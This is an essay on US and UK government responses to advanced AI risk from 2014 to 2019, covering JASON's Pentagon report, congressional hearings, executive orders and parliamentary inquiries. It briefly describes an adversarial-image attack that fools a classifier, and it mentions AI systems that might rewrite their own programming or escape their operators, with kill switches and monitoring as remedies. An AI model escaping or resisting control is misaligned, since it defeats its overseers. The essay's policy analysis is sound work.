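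JASON's best evidence came from board games, where people had twice mistaken a hard task for one that required a general mind. In 1997, after a computer beat the world chess champion, The New York Times wrote that a computer victory over a human champion at Go would show that AI was becoming as good as the real thing. Google's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in 2016 by combining neural networks with a massive search through possible moves, and JASON pointed out that it had done so without any breakthrough in general cognition.

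JASON thought that the word "autonomy" confused the public. It can mean free will or following a complicated set of rules without supervision, as an automatic machine does. JASON wrote that the Pentagon's weapons were autonomous only in the second sense and were not even a small step towards machines that set their own goals.

This distinction leaves out the case that worried Russell and Bostrom. The robot vacuum cleaner did not choose its goal, and no one had written a rule telling it to act as it did. JASON's chapter on reinforcement learning described the method that produces such behaviour. A programmer gives a computer a score to maximise, and the computer discovers which actions raise it. One program had already used the technique to learn to play about half of a set of 43 Atari games better than people.

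JASON also had little support for the phrase "at best uninformed". It cited no survey of computer scientists and relied on the AI100 study panel, a group of prominent AI researchers. The panel had found no cause for concern that AI was an "imminent" threat, but it had considered only the period to 2030, so its finding is compatible with worrying about 2050. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute told Motherboard, for its article *Elite Scientists Have Told the Pentagon That AI Won't Threaten Humanity*, that he agreed existential threats were unlikely in the near term. He thought autonomous weapons were the urgent problem and wanted a treaty on them.

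### JASON on reliability

JASON's view of the reliability of existing systems was much closer to that of the people it had called uninformed. The fourth chapter of its report argues that deep learning may be inherently weak in what engineers call the "ilities", such as reliability, maintainability and verifiability.

Training a neural network means adjusting millions or billions of numbers until the network gives good answers. Nobody chooses these numbers individually, and they depend on the training data and even on its order. Two networks trained for the same job will therefore have different numbers and will probably disagree in unusual cases. JASON concluded that nobody can know how a network would respond to every possible input.

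JASON gave an example from an experiment by Ian Goodfellow and two colleagues, in which a network correctly identified a photograph of a panda with 57.7 per cent confidence. The researchers calculated which tiny changes to the image would push the network most directly towards a different answer, and applied them. The new image still looked like a panda to a person, but the network classified it as a gibbon with 99.3 per cent confidence. JASON thought mistakes like this might be tolerable in some commercial products but probably not in weapons.

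The chapter strengthens the case for concern about general AI, although JASON did not draw that conclusion. If engineers cannot predict what a picture classifier will do, they will find it even harder to vouch for a system that plans and acts. JASON suggested making neural networks one part of a larger system in which other parts supervise them. This is sensible for a target-recognition program, but it depends on engineers knowing in advance what the supervising parts should look for.

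JASON made six recommendations. It wanted the Pentagon to:

- follow the fastest-moving areas of AI and fund basic research in them;
- support a true engineering discipline for AI, with particular attention to reliability;
- keep its research on general AI "modest" and give significant support to AI that assists people;
- label its own large data sets and save operational data for research;
- give researchers shared access to data and computing power;
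- look for uses of AI in small embedded devices.

JASON's advice on general AI did not separate research on building it from research on controlling it. The modest budget it advised for building general AI might have pleased someone who feared the technology, but the advice also gave programme managers no reason to fund work on control. JASON offered no list of milestones either. It observed that each success in AI moves the boundary between AI and general AI, because people stop counting the achievement as a sign of general intelligence. Officials therefore have good reason to write down their tests for general AI beforehand.

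### Which premises time has overtaken

JASON's finding that AI progress was specific to each domain has held up worst. The group saw AI as a set of separate specialities, in which an expert on vision might know little about language. Language models have made this view outdated, along with the National Science and Technology Council's similar one.

JASON also identified the need for large sets of labelled data as perhaps the biggest obstacle to using deep learning. To train a picture classifier, for example, people have to label a great many photographs. Training a language model avoids most of this work because the model learns to predict the next word, which ordinary text already contains. JASON described this method in a passage on networks that process sequences, and mentioned translation and question answering as uses. It did not foresee how general the results would become when companies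 applied the method to far more text.

The scale of computing has changed just as much. In 2017 engineers designed networks to train in two weeks on 8 to 16 graphics processors. JASON calculated that doubling both the network and its training data would quadruple the training time, and it expected only slow gains from better chip manufacturing. The calculation was sound, but companies got past the limit by spending far more money and linking tens of thousands of processors together. JASON had partly anticipated this, as it found that increasingly only large organisations could afford the most advanced research.

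In one passage, JASON nearly undermined its own conclusion. It showed a street scene with an accordion player and said no machine could discuss whether a passer-by would put money in the player's bag. It then admitted that deep learning might do so plausibly with a large enough record of human behaviour, and that no clear line separated existing abilities from those that seemed to need general intelligence. Models that take both pictures and text can now discuss such a scene.

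JASON was also too optimistic about self-driving cars. It thought policy was holding them back more than technology was, even though another chapter of its report described how old lane markings, snow and careless children make driving hard to automate. Engineers kept struggling with such cases for years.

Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* reports that some researchers still think present methods need supplementing before they can produce general intelligence, because models have trouble with long-term planning, continual learning and cause and effect. Their doubt is narrower than JASON's because it concerns what a broadly capable system still lacks. JASON's warning about verification needs the least revision, because engineers still cannot prove how a large network will behave.

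Steven Aftergood of the Federation of American Scientists, who first reported on the JASON study, told Motherboard that the group's reports do not set policy but are often influential and give the Pentagon a "reality check". A Pentagon spokesperson said the department considered the reports carefully when deciding what research to fund. Officials who wanted to ignore general AI could cite the study as the view of eminent scientists.

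### The National Security Commission on AI

In 2017 Greg Allen and Taniel Chan wrote a study for IARPA, the research agency for the US intelligence services, comparing AI with nuclear, aerospace, cyber and biological technology. Harvard's Belfer Center published it. All four technologies can cause disasters by accident as well as in war, and one state can be ahead of another in each of them, so a security agency can draw lessons from their history about safety or about getting ahead of other states.

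In September 2017 Vladimir Putin said that whoever led in AI would become "the ruler of the world". Defense Media Network presents the Pentagon's next steps as a swift response. In June 2018 Patrick Shanahan, the deputy secretary of defense, established a Joint Artificial Intelligence Center to bring AI into military use. The 2019 defence authorization act, which became law in August 2018, created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence to advise on what advances in AI meant for national security. Its members included executives from large technology firms. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired it, and Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, was vice chairman.

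Work's earlier career helps explain the commission's outlook. At the Pentagon he had promoted the Third Offset Strategy, a plan to use AI and autonomous systems to gain an advantage over rivals nearly as strong as the United States. The first two "offsets" were nuclear weapons and precision-guided munitions. JASON had found that AI was essential to all five elements of the strategy and that none of them depended on general AI.

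In November 2019, Schmidt and Work presented Congress with the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence's *Interim Report*, an initial assessment of AI and national security. The appendices cover practical matters for a government that wants to adopt AI quickly. They explain what AI is, list the business problems between the Pentagon and technology companies, and set out a model of the AI workforce.

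*AI in Context*, part of the 2021 final report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, lists progress "toward more general artificial intelligence" as one line of research among several, alongside edge computing and teamwork between people and machines. The commission observed that existing systems had narrow, deep abilities fundamentally unlike a person's. The report's chapter on defence, *Foundations of Future Defense*, opens with a warning from senior military leaders that the United States could lose its technical superiority in the coming years, with China and Russia as the main challengers. The commission was temporary and covered national security in general rather than advanced AI risk in particular.

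### Why rivalry came first

Planners can prepare for a rare event more easily when they can watch someone getting ready to cause it. A surprise attack needs missiles, troops and money, which intelligence agencies know how to count. Loss of control of a general AI might begin as an accident in an American company, with no enemy to watch, and preventing that was not obviously the Pentagon's job. JASON, an advisory group, had also told the Pentagon that the technology was far off.

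Military AI was already in use. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (April 2018), written for members of Congress, described algorithms meant to speed up target identification in Iraq and Syria. It also described China as a leading competitor that was developing autonomous military vehicles, and Russia as active in military AI.

There is a good case for putting military competition ahead of hypothetical risks from AI. The United States had real rivals, and a state that falls behind militarily may not get a second chance. *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, dismisses claims that AI poses an existential threat and describes global nuclear war as the only real threat of that kind that technology has produced. Someone who accepts this would rather spend additional money on deterrence than on a hypothetical danger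 from AI.

Taking general AI seriously can even strengthen the argument. In March 2025 Jim Mitre of the research organisation RAND asked senators to imagine a company with a model equal to a million of the best programmers. In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, Mitre (2025) warned that this could upset the balance between attack and defence in cyberspace. The Washington Times (2025) reported that he also told the senators general AI might bring a "decisive wonder weapon" and a large advantage to whoever had it first. If so, coming second could be disastrous. SCSP, a Washington policy group, judged in its *AGI Memo* (2025) that the United States led in model performance but that China was better organised to pursue general AI.

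This argument is weak because being first helps only if the winner can control what it has built. A machine that escapes its operators endangers the country that made it as well as that country's rivals. Competition also makes such a failure more likely. JASON had already noticed that the push for rapid progress in deep learning was drawing developers away from rigorous software engineering, and an arms race would increase that pressure. Launchbury's answer in Pittsburgh was that the United States should be fast and secure. That is a fine aim, but JASON had found that the methods for being secure were immature.

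Some defence writers now reject the earlier priorities. In *DoD & AGI Preparedness*, Beall (2025) ranks general AI above both nuclear threats and great-power competition, though his remedies still include export controls, faster military adoption of AI, and diplomacy with China. In *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, Zweibelson (2026) argues that conventional military frameworks cannot contain or manage general AI, which would make a lead over China much less reassuring.

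The Pentagon did not have to settle this dispute to act in the 2010s. It could have put rivalry first and still set aside a few million dollars a year for research on controlling general AI, a small sum for a department already buying AI for its weapons. The case for deterrence explains why such work would come second, but not why it had no dedicated budget. Even later proposals tend to approach general AI through rivalry. For example, an amendment submitted to the U.S. House of Representatives in June 2026 would have the Pentagon set up a dedicated cell to monitor progress towards general AI in China and other adversary countries.

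## Congress and the Trump administration, 2016 to 2019

Unlike the White House, Congress could pass laws and set aside money. It held its first hearing solely on AI on 30 November 2016, three weeks after Donald Trump won the presidency. Over the next three years, OpenAI testified about general AI in both chambers and a few members proposed an advisory committee, but Congress passed no law on loss of control over AI. The Trump administration concentrated on keeping the United States ahead in AI, and its main AI policies did not address superintelligence.

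### The Senate hearing of 2016

Senator Ted Cruz of Texas chaired "The Dawn of Artificial Intelligence", a hearing of a Senate subcommittee on space, science and competitiveness. In his opening statement, he warned that falling behind China or Russia could harm national security (Office of Sen. Ted Cruz, *Sen. Cruz Chairs First Congressional Hearing on Artificial Intelligence*, 2016). He told Congress to consider jobs and privacy but did not mention loss of control.

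Four witnesses testified: Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, Andrew Moore of Carnegie Mellon University, Steve Chien of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's co-founder and chief technology officer. Route Fifty (2016) reported that Cruz asked them how worried people should be and then whether anyone knew "when Skynet goes online", a reference to the AI that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films. He also asked about Musk's remark that AI researchers might be "summoning the demon".

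Horvitz told a Senate committee that Skynet's abilities were nowhere near possible with current technology, and Moore called existing systems "idiot savants". But CRA's *Senate Committee Examines the “Dawn of Artificial Intelligence”* (2016), an account by an association of computing researchers, reports that the witnesses also agreed it was time to start thinking about the dangers. Horvitz gave the example of how to stop systems from changing their own programming.

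In his written testimony, *Reflections on the Status and Future of Artificial Intelligence*, Horvitz (2016) described this fear as a subject for research and development. He suggested mathematical proofs that limit a system's behaviour, constant monitoring, and fail-safe designs that engineers use elsewhere. He could also imagine more formal industry standards on ethics, provided they did not impede innovation.

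In *Statement of Greg Brockman*, Brockman reminded the senators that Altman and Musk chaired OpenAI. He asked for more money for basic research, public contests to measure what AI could do, and regular meetings between companies and the National Science and Technology Council's AI subcommittee. From these meetings, companies could learn what to track in their own work so that officials could judge how to respond. Brockman did not ask for regulation, although Altman and Musk had both favoured it, by their own accounts. Altman had planned a letter on regulation, and the hearing would have been a natural occasion for it.

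Brockman's testimony left it unclear whether general AI was imminent or as much as a century away. He wrote that the field was "moving from an era of narrow AI systems to general ones", but The Register's *American supremacy, space, liability, funding, openness* (2016) reports that he told the senators general AI could be "ten to a hundred years away". The two statements are compatible only because his written definition of general AI covered any system with several abilities that could improvise when it ran into trouble, a much weaker requirement than matching a person at everything.

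Members were more concerned about jobs. According to Inverse, Senator Bill Nelson of Florida also cited Musk, but for his prediction that robots would leave many people dependent on the government for a living. The recommendation the senators heard most often was to spend more on basic research.

### Musk and the governors

Elon Musk called for AI regulation on 15 July 2017, at the summer meeting of the National Governors Association in Rhode Island. He argued that governments usually regulate an industry only after many people have been hurt, and that with AI this would be too late. He wanted a regulatory agency that would first study the technology, then write rules once it understood the danger.

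Doug Ducey, the governor of Arizona, was surprised that Musk wanted regulation before anyone knew exactly what they were dealing with. Musk replied that the first task was to find out. This answers much of Ducey's objection, since an agency that only gathers information imposes little on anyone. But Musk was asking state officials for something only Congress could create, a national regulator. A state could only pass its own AI law.

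Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, called talk of AI doomsday "pretty irresponsible", and Elon Musk answered that Zuckerberg's understanding of the subject was limited. The roboticist Rodney Brooks asked what behaviour Musk wanted a rule to change. Musk had the same difficulty as Stuart Russell in 2015, because he could not say what an agency should eventually forbid, only what it should study.

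### The FUTURE of AI Act

On 12 December 2017, Representative John Delaney of Maryland and Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington introduced identical bills, as Gin (2018) reported on a patent law blog. The bills proposed a body that would study AI but not regulate it. The same day, a Senate subcommittee held a hearing on machine learning, published as the Senate Commerce Committee's *Digital Decision-Making* (2019).

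The US Congress' *FUTURE of Artificial Intelligence Act of 2017* would have required the secretary of commerce to set up a federal advisory committee on AI. The committee would have advised on matters such as competitiveness, the workforce, education and ethics, but would have had no power to make rules.

The bill also defined general AI as a "notional future artificial intelligence system" whose behaviour is at least as advanced as a person's across the range of cognitive, emotional and social behaviour. This was a higher bar than that of the White House's National Science and Technology Council, which had mentioned only cognitive tasks. A machine that could do all of a scientist's intellectual work but could not comfort a friend might meet only the council's definition. The difference would matter if a later law relied on the bill's definition, for example to require companies to report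 when they were close to building general AI, because the first machine with dangerous abilities might not have any social skills.

A lawyer writing on Mondaq called the distinction between narrow and general AI "nice but unnecessary", because general AI was not going to happen any time soon. That view is reasonable when applied to a committee with no powers. Techdirt's *Washington's Growing AI Anxiety* praised the sponsors' moderation but criticised the bill's definition of AI and doubted that the committee could do everything the bill assigned it. It also noted that Senator Brian Schatz of Hawaii had called for a separate AI commission.

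The bill never became law. The House version attracted eight cosponsors, six Democrats and two Republicans, and had its last major action on 22 May 2018, according to ProPublica's *H.R.4625*. The Senate version went to the commerce committee on the day it was introduced and got no further; LegiScan's *Bill Text* (2017) lists it as "Introduced - Dead". The advisory committee the bill proposed would have covered AI in general and would not have ended inaction on advanced AI risk, but it might have given Congress regular advice on how close general AI was.

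### The House hearing of 2018

General AI was more prominent in the hearing that two House science subcommittees held on 26 June 2018. The House Science Committee's *Hearing Charter* (2018) stated that the hearing's purpose was to understand the state of AI and the difference between narrow and general AI. Brockman testified again, alongside Tim Persons and Fei-Fei Li. Persons was the chief scientist of the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits and investigates for Congress. Li, a Stanford professor, spoke for the education charity AI4ALL.

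In the House Science Committee hearing transcript *Artificial Intelligence* (2018), Barbara Comstock of Virginia began by saying that general AI was decades away. She quoted Musk's warning that AI was a fundamental risk to civilisation and asked whether people might one day lose control of their machines. She said that scientists were discussing this possibility, "as farfetched as that sounds," but that her constituents worried about less existential matters, such as privacy and jobs.

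Brockman's message had changed considerably since 2016.

| | To the Senate, November 2016 | To the House, June 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| What general AI is | Systems with several abilities that can solve many tasks and improvise | Highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work |
| When it might arrive | Ten to a hundred years away | Unknown, but possibly sooner than people commonly expected |
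| Main concerns | Developers might leave safety and security until too late | Badly specified goals, malicious users, an economy growing out of control, and an arms race |
| What government should do | Fund research, run contests, monitor progress and meet companies | Measure progress and prepare for international coordination |

Brockman's definition of general AI had become much more demanding, yet he was less willing to call the technology remote because of the growth in computing power. OpenAI had found that the amount used in the largest training runs had doubled every three and a half months since 2012, a 300,000-fold increase. It would have grown only twelvefold at the historical pace of improvement in computer chips. Brockman expected the growth to continue for at least five years, even without any new kind of hardware. He did not know whether that would be enough to produce general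 AI, but he told the members that "we can't confidently rule it out".

Persons had testified that general AI was unlikely for decades, "if at all". Daniel Lipinski of Illinois noticed that Persons and Brockman disagreed and asked both to explain why. Brockman repeated the figures. Persons replied that the real problems were extremely complex and that human intelligence was hard to copy when nobody had properly defined it.

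Persons was right that more computing power does not guarantee a general mind. But his point about definitions justified uncertainty about the date rather than a late one, and Brockman had avoided the problem by defining general AI by the work it could do. Brockman had measured one driver of progress and admitted that he didn't know how far it would go. He also mentioned in passing that one of OpenAI's recent networks had learned by reading 7,000 books, and none of the members asked about it. That network was the first of OpenAI's GPT language models.

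In *Testimony of Mr. Greg Brockman*, Brockman said he thought the main danger was rapid change, which might leave people in a bad situation before they realised where they were heading. He warned that a military arms race would put pressure on a country to deploy general AI before checking that it was safe, and that a hostile international climate would make a good outcome less likely. This directly challenged the way members usually talked about AI. Randy Weber of Texas asked the three witnesses to answer yes or no on whether losing dominance in AI would put the United States in a really bad spot. All of them, including Brockman, said yes.

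Marc Veasey of Texas asked whether AI doomsday scenarios deserved concern. Brockman compared general AI to the internet as someone in the late 1950s might have imagined it, but said general AI would develop much faster. Persons advised members to consider the actual risks of each application rather than science fiction. Li later said her own doomsday scenario was waking up in twenty years to find that the field still lacked diversity.

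In the most important exchange for policy, Jerry McNerney of California asked how the government should respond and whether it needed a specific agency. OpenAI's Brockman said it did not, because existing agencies were "well set up for this". He named the GAO, a Pentagon innovation unit and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops technical standards. His answer was the opposite of what Altman, OpenAI's co-founder, had written three years earlier.

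When Debbie Lesko of Arizona asked who was guarding against espionage, Brockman said that AI researchers usually published their work and that each company decided for itself what was too powerful to share. This answer is in tension with his confidence in the agencies, because if companies started to publish less, as the National Science and Technology Council had feared, agencies without any power to demand information would find it harder to measure progress.

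Bill Foster of Illinois, a former particle physicist who had used neural networks in the 1990s, thought the problem was Congress itself. He asked whether anyone on the panel believed Congress had enough technical capacity to deal with issues like AI, and nobody said yes. He wanted to revive the Office of Technology Assessment, which had advised Congress on science until members stopped funding it in the 1990s. He called the GAO's report good but said that its experts had met a year earlier and that some of their opinions were already out of date.

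Members left the hearing with several bills to consider, but none about general AI. Comstock introduced one that day that would direct NIST to support AI and data science. In September 2018 Will Hurd of Texas and Robin Kelly of Illinois, the senior Republican and Democrat on a House oversight subcommittee, published a white paper, *Rise of the Machines*, after holding three hearings of their own. It concentrated on jobs, privacy, bias and malicious use. OpenAI again sent a witness to a House science hearing in June 2019, where members and witnesses discussed bias, work and the economy, according to COSSA's *House Science Committee Hosts Hearing on Societal and Ethical Implications*.

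### The Trump White House

In March 2017, Treasury Secretary Steven Mnuchin told the news site Axios that AI taking American jobs was "not even on our radar screen" and was 50 to 100 years away. Critics were astonished, because Obama's economists had warned three months earlier that automation could threaten many jobs within a decade or two. Mnuchin later said he had been thinking of something like R2-D2, the robot in *Star Wars*, and that he knew robotics and self-driving cars were arriving.

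If so, he had unintentionally made a forecast about general AI, and it fell within the range that Brockman had given the Senate four months before. But the question had been about jobs, so the remark doesn't show whether anyone at the Treasury had considered loss of control.

On 10 May 2018 the White House invited more than 100 people from companies, universities and government to a summit on AI for American industry. Michael Kratsios, then the most senior official at OSTP, told them that the administration was "not in the business of conquering imaginary beasts" and would not bind itself to international commitments "rooted in fear of worst-case scenarios". He also announced a select committee of senior officials, a standing body that would coordinate federal work on AI with the aim of promoting the technology.

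Obama's officials had asked the government to watch for milestones towards general AI, but Kratsios proposed no such precaution. Six weeks after his speech, Brockman told the House that governments should start laying the foundations for international coordination, which also conflicts with what Kratsios had said.

Trump signed Executive Order 13859, *Maintaining American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, on 11 February 2019. It told federal agencies to:

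- give AI priority when they planned their research budgets;
- make more government data and computing power available to researchers;
- help workers to gain the skills they would need;
- prepare for guidance from the White House budget office on how to regulate uses of AI while reducing barriers to them.

The order also required NIST to plan for technical standards to support reliable and trustworthy systems. But it did not mention general AI or superintelligence, renew the request to watch for milestones, or provide new money. Neither the updated research plan that followed in June nor the security commission Congress created in 2018 changed the government's position on advanced AI risk.

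### Whether the light touch was a choice

Adam Thierer, a policy analyst who has long argued that people should be free to try new technologies without first asking permission, believes the Obama and Trump administrations both deliberately took a "light touch" to AI. They followed the Clinton administration's approach to the internet in the 1990s, which let companies experiment and mostly dealt with harms as they appeared. American companies came to dominate the industry. A regulator who had tried to write rules in advance would probably have guessed wrong, and the public would never have known what it had missed.

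The official texts support the claim that the White House chose this approach. Obama's officials considered broad regulation but preferred to adapt existing rules, and Kratsios defended restraint as a principle. The two administrations' policies were similar, but Obama's officials had weighed fears of superintelligence, while Kratsios spoke as if worst cases did not deserve attention.

It is harder to show that restraint helped innovation. The United States led in AI, but Brockman told the House that talent mattered most for keeping that lead, and Foster credited immigrants. No otherwise identical country regulated AI in 2016, so there is nothing to compare the United States with. The comparison with the internet also assumes that governments can correct mistakes afterwards, which people worried about superintelligence doubt.

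The argument against the light-touch approach is that it left the government without the knowledge to recognize when that approach should end. Brundage and Bryson made a version of this argument in 2016, when they called for a commission to build expertise. Foster's question in 2018 suggests that little had improved in Congress. At the same hearing, Gary Palmer of Alabama worried that the government could not compete with companies for skilled AI staff, and proposed paying for students' education in return for four or five years of federal service.

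A supporter of light regulation could accept all of this, because hiring experts and measuring progress restrict nobody. Brockman, whose company stood to gain from light regulation, asked for measurement both times he testified. Thierer's argument therefore explains why neither administration licensed AI developers, but not why Congress failed to pass a bill for a purely advisory committee.

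## The United Kingdom's parliamentary inquiries and the government's replies

The British government published a warning about general AI in November 2014, almost two years before the White House report. It appeared in a volume of evidence for the first annual report of Sir Mark Walport, the Government Chief Scientific Adviser. Committees in both houses of Parliament later held inquiries into AI. By the end of 2018 the government had founded or announced three new bodies for AI, but it wanted them to help the industry grow and to earn public trust in how organisations used data.

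### The chief scientific adviser's report of 2014

The volume includes *Managing existential risk from emerging technologies* (Beckstead and Ord, 2014), a chapter by two Oxford researchers on risks that threaten to wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. It begins with a calculation to show that people should worry more about their own inventions than about nature. Humans have existed for about 2,000 centuries. If nature had had a 1 in 500 chance of destroying them in each century, their chance of lasting this long would have been (1 − 1/500)²⁰⁰⁰, or about 1.8 per cent. The natural risk is therefore probably lower than that. The chapter gives a similar figure, below 2 per cent, for the chance that *Homo erectus* would have survived its 18,000 centuries at a risk of 1 in 5,000 per century. The correct figure is about 2.7 per cent, which makes little difference to the argument.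 Nuclear weapons, by contrast, nearly caused a catastrophe within decades of their invention.

On AI, Beckstead and Ord used a 2012 survey of the 100 most-cited people in the field. The median respondent gave a 50 per cent chance that by 2050 a machine would be able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The survey's estimates were 8 per cent for an "extremely bad" outcome, meaning existential catastrophe, and 20 per cent for an "extremely good" one. Beckstead and Ord warned readers not to take these numbers at face value, because only 29 people had replied and knowing how to build AI does not make someone good at predicting its effects on society. They also criticised AAAI's sceptical 2009 panel for calling radical outcomes unlikely without giving reasons and for including none of the people who were worried.

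They concluded that nobody could rule out a genuine risk. They wanted further investigation and wanted the government to include AI in its horizon scanning, the regular search for future threats and opportunities. They thought stronger action against existential risks would probably involve regulation, and that politics would discourage it because companies and regulators would notice the costs, while the benefits would be spread over everybody, including people not yet born.

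Huw Price and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge contributed a case study on geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the planet's climate, to the same chapter. One of their points applies well to AI. A country can decide not to use geoengineering, but short-term benefits and commercial pressure make the development of some other technologies likely, so governments can at most steer it.

The volume carried a disclaimer that none of this was government policy, and Walport himself was wary of such arguments. According to the Royal Society of Biology's *Innovation and GM* (2014), he advised people to "be careful of the 'Pandora's box' argument", which holds that a new technology may have unforeseen consequences that threaten the human race. He wanted them to be clear and specific about applications instead. This advice is sensible for a genetically modified crop, since officials can ask what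 it is for and where farmers will plant it. It is much less helpful for general AI, because a system that could do almost anything has no particular application to assess.

### What MPs heard in 2016

The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee asked the government for a short statement of the evidence behind its approach to AI, and the government was unable to produce one. The committee therefore opened an inquiry in March 2016, which led to its report *Robotics and artificial intelligence* (2016). The MPs received 67 written submissions, questioned 12 witnesses and visited DeepMind in London.

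General AI came up in the first question of the hearing on 24 May, according to the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2016). Nicola Blackwood, the committee's chair, quoted Musk's remark about "summoning the demon" and asked how far AI had really come. Nick Jennings, speaking for the Royal Society's working group on machine learning, said that the general AI of the movies was "an extremely long way away". Owen Cotton-Barratt of the Future of Humanity Institute said that, across several surveys, the average expert gave human-level AI an even chance of arriving by some time between 2040 and 2050, and perhaps a 10 per cent chance of arriving in the 2020s. The two answers are not far apart on the most likely date, but Jennings did not mention the 10 per cent chance of an earlier one.

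Blackwood then asked what legislators should consider immediately. Cotton-Barratt said it was too early for definitive answers to the long-term questions and MPs should not try to write any. He advised them to check that their rules for present systems would still work if the systems became far more capable, because such rules are hard to change later.

The government's plan for driverless cars, published that July, shows how his test might work. It proposed to extend compulsory motor insurance to cover faults in the vehicle and to let the courts decide who was responsible. Compensation after the event is a reasonable way to deal with a car crash, but it would be no use against a disaster too large for any insurer to pay for. A government that applied the test would therefore see that more powerful systems needed a different approach.

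Cotton-Barratt was more definite about weapons, suggesting that letting machines decide to take lives might be a "natural bright line" that people should think carefully before crossing. The government had told a United Nations meeting in November 2015 that it was not convinced of the value of new guidelines or legislation on autonomous weapons, although campaigners were already proposing a ban.

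The technical witnesses acknowledged that they could guarantee little. Jennings said that engineers could prove certain things about fixed software, but that doing so for systems that keep adapting was "an area of science that we do not really know how to do". Stephen Muggleton, who spoke for AAAI, wanted a method for finding exactly where a learning system had failed and retraining it. That would suit most products, but it assumes that people could still retrain the system after it had failed, which is in doubt for a superintelligence.

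### The proposal for a standing commission

The committee published its report on 12 October 2016, the same day as the White House's, and discussed general AI more briefly. In one paragraph, it explained that nobody had built general AI, that people disagreed about when or whether anyone would, and that Stephen Hawking and others thought it a mistake to dismiss the idea as science fiction. The committee left Cotton-Barratt's dates out of that paragraph.

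In its chapter on safety, the committee treated research on advanced AI as part of ordinary engineering. It described a "kill switch" that DeepMind was developing with Oxford academics, an example of the interruptibility research that Bostrom had recommended to the White House. It also cited *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*.

In its discussion of governance, the committee named the Future of Humanity Institute and the Cambridge centre as examples of Britain's "intellectual leadership". It emphasized their value to the country's reputation more than their arguments about loss of control. But it did take up a proposal they had made with two allied groups for a commission like the one Baroness Warnock led on fertility treatment in the 1980s. Geoff Mulgan of Nesta, an innovation charity, had made a similar case, complaining that "it's currently no-one's job to work out what needs to be done".

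The committee recommended a standing Commission on Artificial Intelligence at the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science. Lawyers, philosophers, engineers, company representatives and members of the public would sit on it. They would examine the implications of "recent and potential developments" in AI, establish principles, and advise the government on "any regulation required on limits to its progression".

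The last phrase is surprisingly strong for a committee that also thought it too soon for rules covering the whole field. Warnock's inquiry was also a strong precedent because a regulatory authority followed it, as Jennings reminded the MPs. The commission's general remit would not have ended inaction on advanced AI risk as defined earlier, but it would have gone further than any White House recommendation by giving a permanent body a reason to ask whether AI development should have limits.

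### How the government answered the Commons

The Turing Institute welcomed the report within days and offered to take a leading role. Tech Monitor called this a big step towards an AI ethics board, but that was premature because only the government could set up the commission the MPs wanted.

The Council for Science and Technology, which advises the prime minister, also made three recommendations on AI in October: focus on key challenges, invest in facilities that turn research into products, and train more people. It named China, Japan, South Korea, Germany and the United States as countries intent on getting ahead in the next generation of robotics and AI. In her reply (10 Downing Street, 2016), Theresa May stressed the need for skills and the opportunities in health care and hazardous environments.

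In December a parliamentarian asked the government in a written question how far the White House report's recommendations applied to the United Kingdom. Those recommendations included monitoring milestones and asking companies to report their progress. The business department answered by pointing to the Royal Society's study of machine learning and its work with the British Academy on data governance.

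The government formally replied to the committee on 16 January 2017. The Royal Society (2017) welcomed a "signal" that ministers would draw on expertise to find the best principles and "the soundest regulation" for technologies such as AI. In the same statement, the chair of its machine learning project said the project was looking at the next five to ten years. That period suits a study of hospital software, but it ends in 2027, well before the 2040s, when the experts in Cotton-Barratt's surveys expected general AI to become likely.

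The government did not set up the commission in the form the MPs had proposed. In 2018, it listed the three new AI institutions it had chosen instead.

### The Lords and the demand for explanations

The House of Lords appointed its own Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence on 29 June 2017. According to its report, *AI in the UK*, the committee's remit was to consider the "economic, ethical and social implications" of advances in AI. The wording was broad enough to cover human extinction, but it encouraged members to start with the effects of systems already in use.

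The House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence could hardly have overlooked superintelligence, because Nick Bostrom, the best-known writer on the danger of AI, was among its first witnesses. The committee's *Collated Oral Evidence Volume* lists him, Michael Wooldridge, an Oxford computer scientist, and Dame Wendy Hall as the three witnesses who answered its first eight questions. Hall was one of the government's main advisers on AI's commercial promise and co-wrote, with Jérôme Pesenti, a review for the government on how to expand the AI industry.

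The committee's April 2018 report concentrated on ethics. *Artificial Intelligence in the UK*, a summary by the law firm Bird & Bird, notes that the committee wanted companies, schools and public services to make good use of AI, warned against a few technology giants monopolising it, and saw no need for a new AI regulator. Bostrom's appearance would not necessarily have changed the committee's view on a regulator, since he had told the White House that regulation was premature.

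One of the committee's recommendations could nevertheless have slowed the development of advanced AI. The committee thought it unacceptable to deploy a system that could substantially affect someone's life unless the system could give "a full and satisfactory explanation" of its decisions. It accepted that this might mean delaying the use of deep neural networks for some purposes until researchers found a way to explain them. It also wanted regulators in safety-critical fields to have the power to require more transparent AI, even if it was less accurate.

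The peers were thinking of decisions about matters such as loans and medical treatment. But a general AI built from neural networks would also affect people's lives, and nobody in 2018 knew how to get full explanations of such networks' decisions. Although the principle did not mention superintelligence, applied strictly it would have kept general AI out of use until somebody solved a central problem in AI safety. It would not have stopped a laboratory from training and testing a dangerous system without deploying it.

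The government was unwilling to go that far. It agreed in the Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy's *Government response to House of Lords Artificial Intelligence Select Committee’s Report* (2018) that transparency was important, but warned that an "overemphasis" on it could deter development and that it could be "prohibitively difficult" with deep learning. This is a fair argument for a program that finds tumours better than any doctor but can't explain how, since patients could die if an explanation were required. The argument is poor when applied to more powerful systems, because the difficulty of understanding them is itself a reason for caution.

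The committee and the government also differed on how to talk about AI. The committee had found some press coverage sensationalist, but said the government should not try to promote an entirely positive view. The government replied that it was working towards "a more constructive narrative" and wanted to move the debate in a healthier direction. Like the officials in Pittsburgh, it seems to have treated public anxiety partly as an obstacle to the use of AI.

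The Data Protection Act 2018 set a binding rule on some uses of AI in Britain. A person subject to certain fully automated decisions has 21 days to ask the organisation to reconsider or to involve a human. The rule protects people from particular decisions by existing systems, so it doesn't count as action on advanced AI risk.
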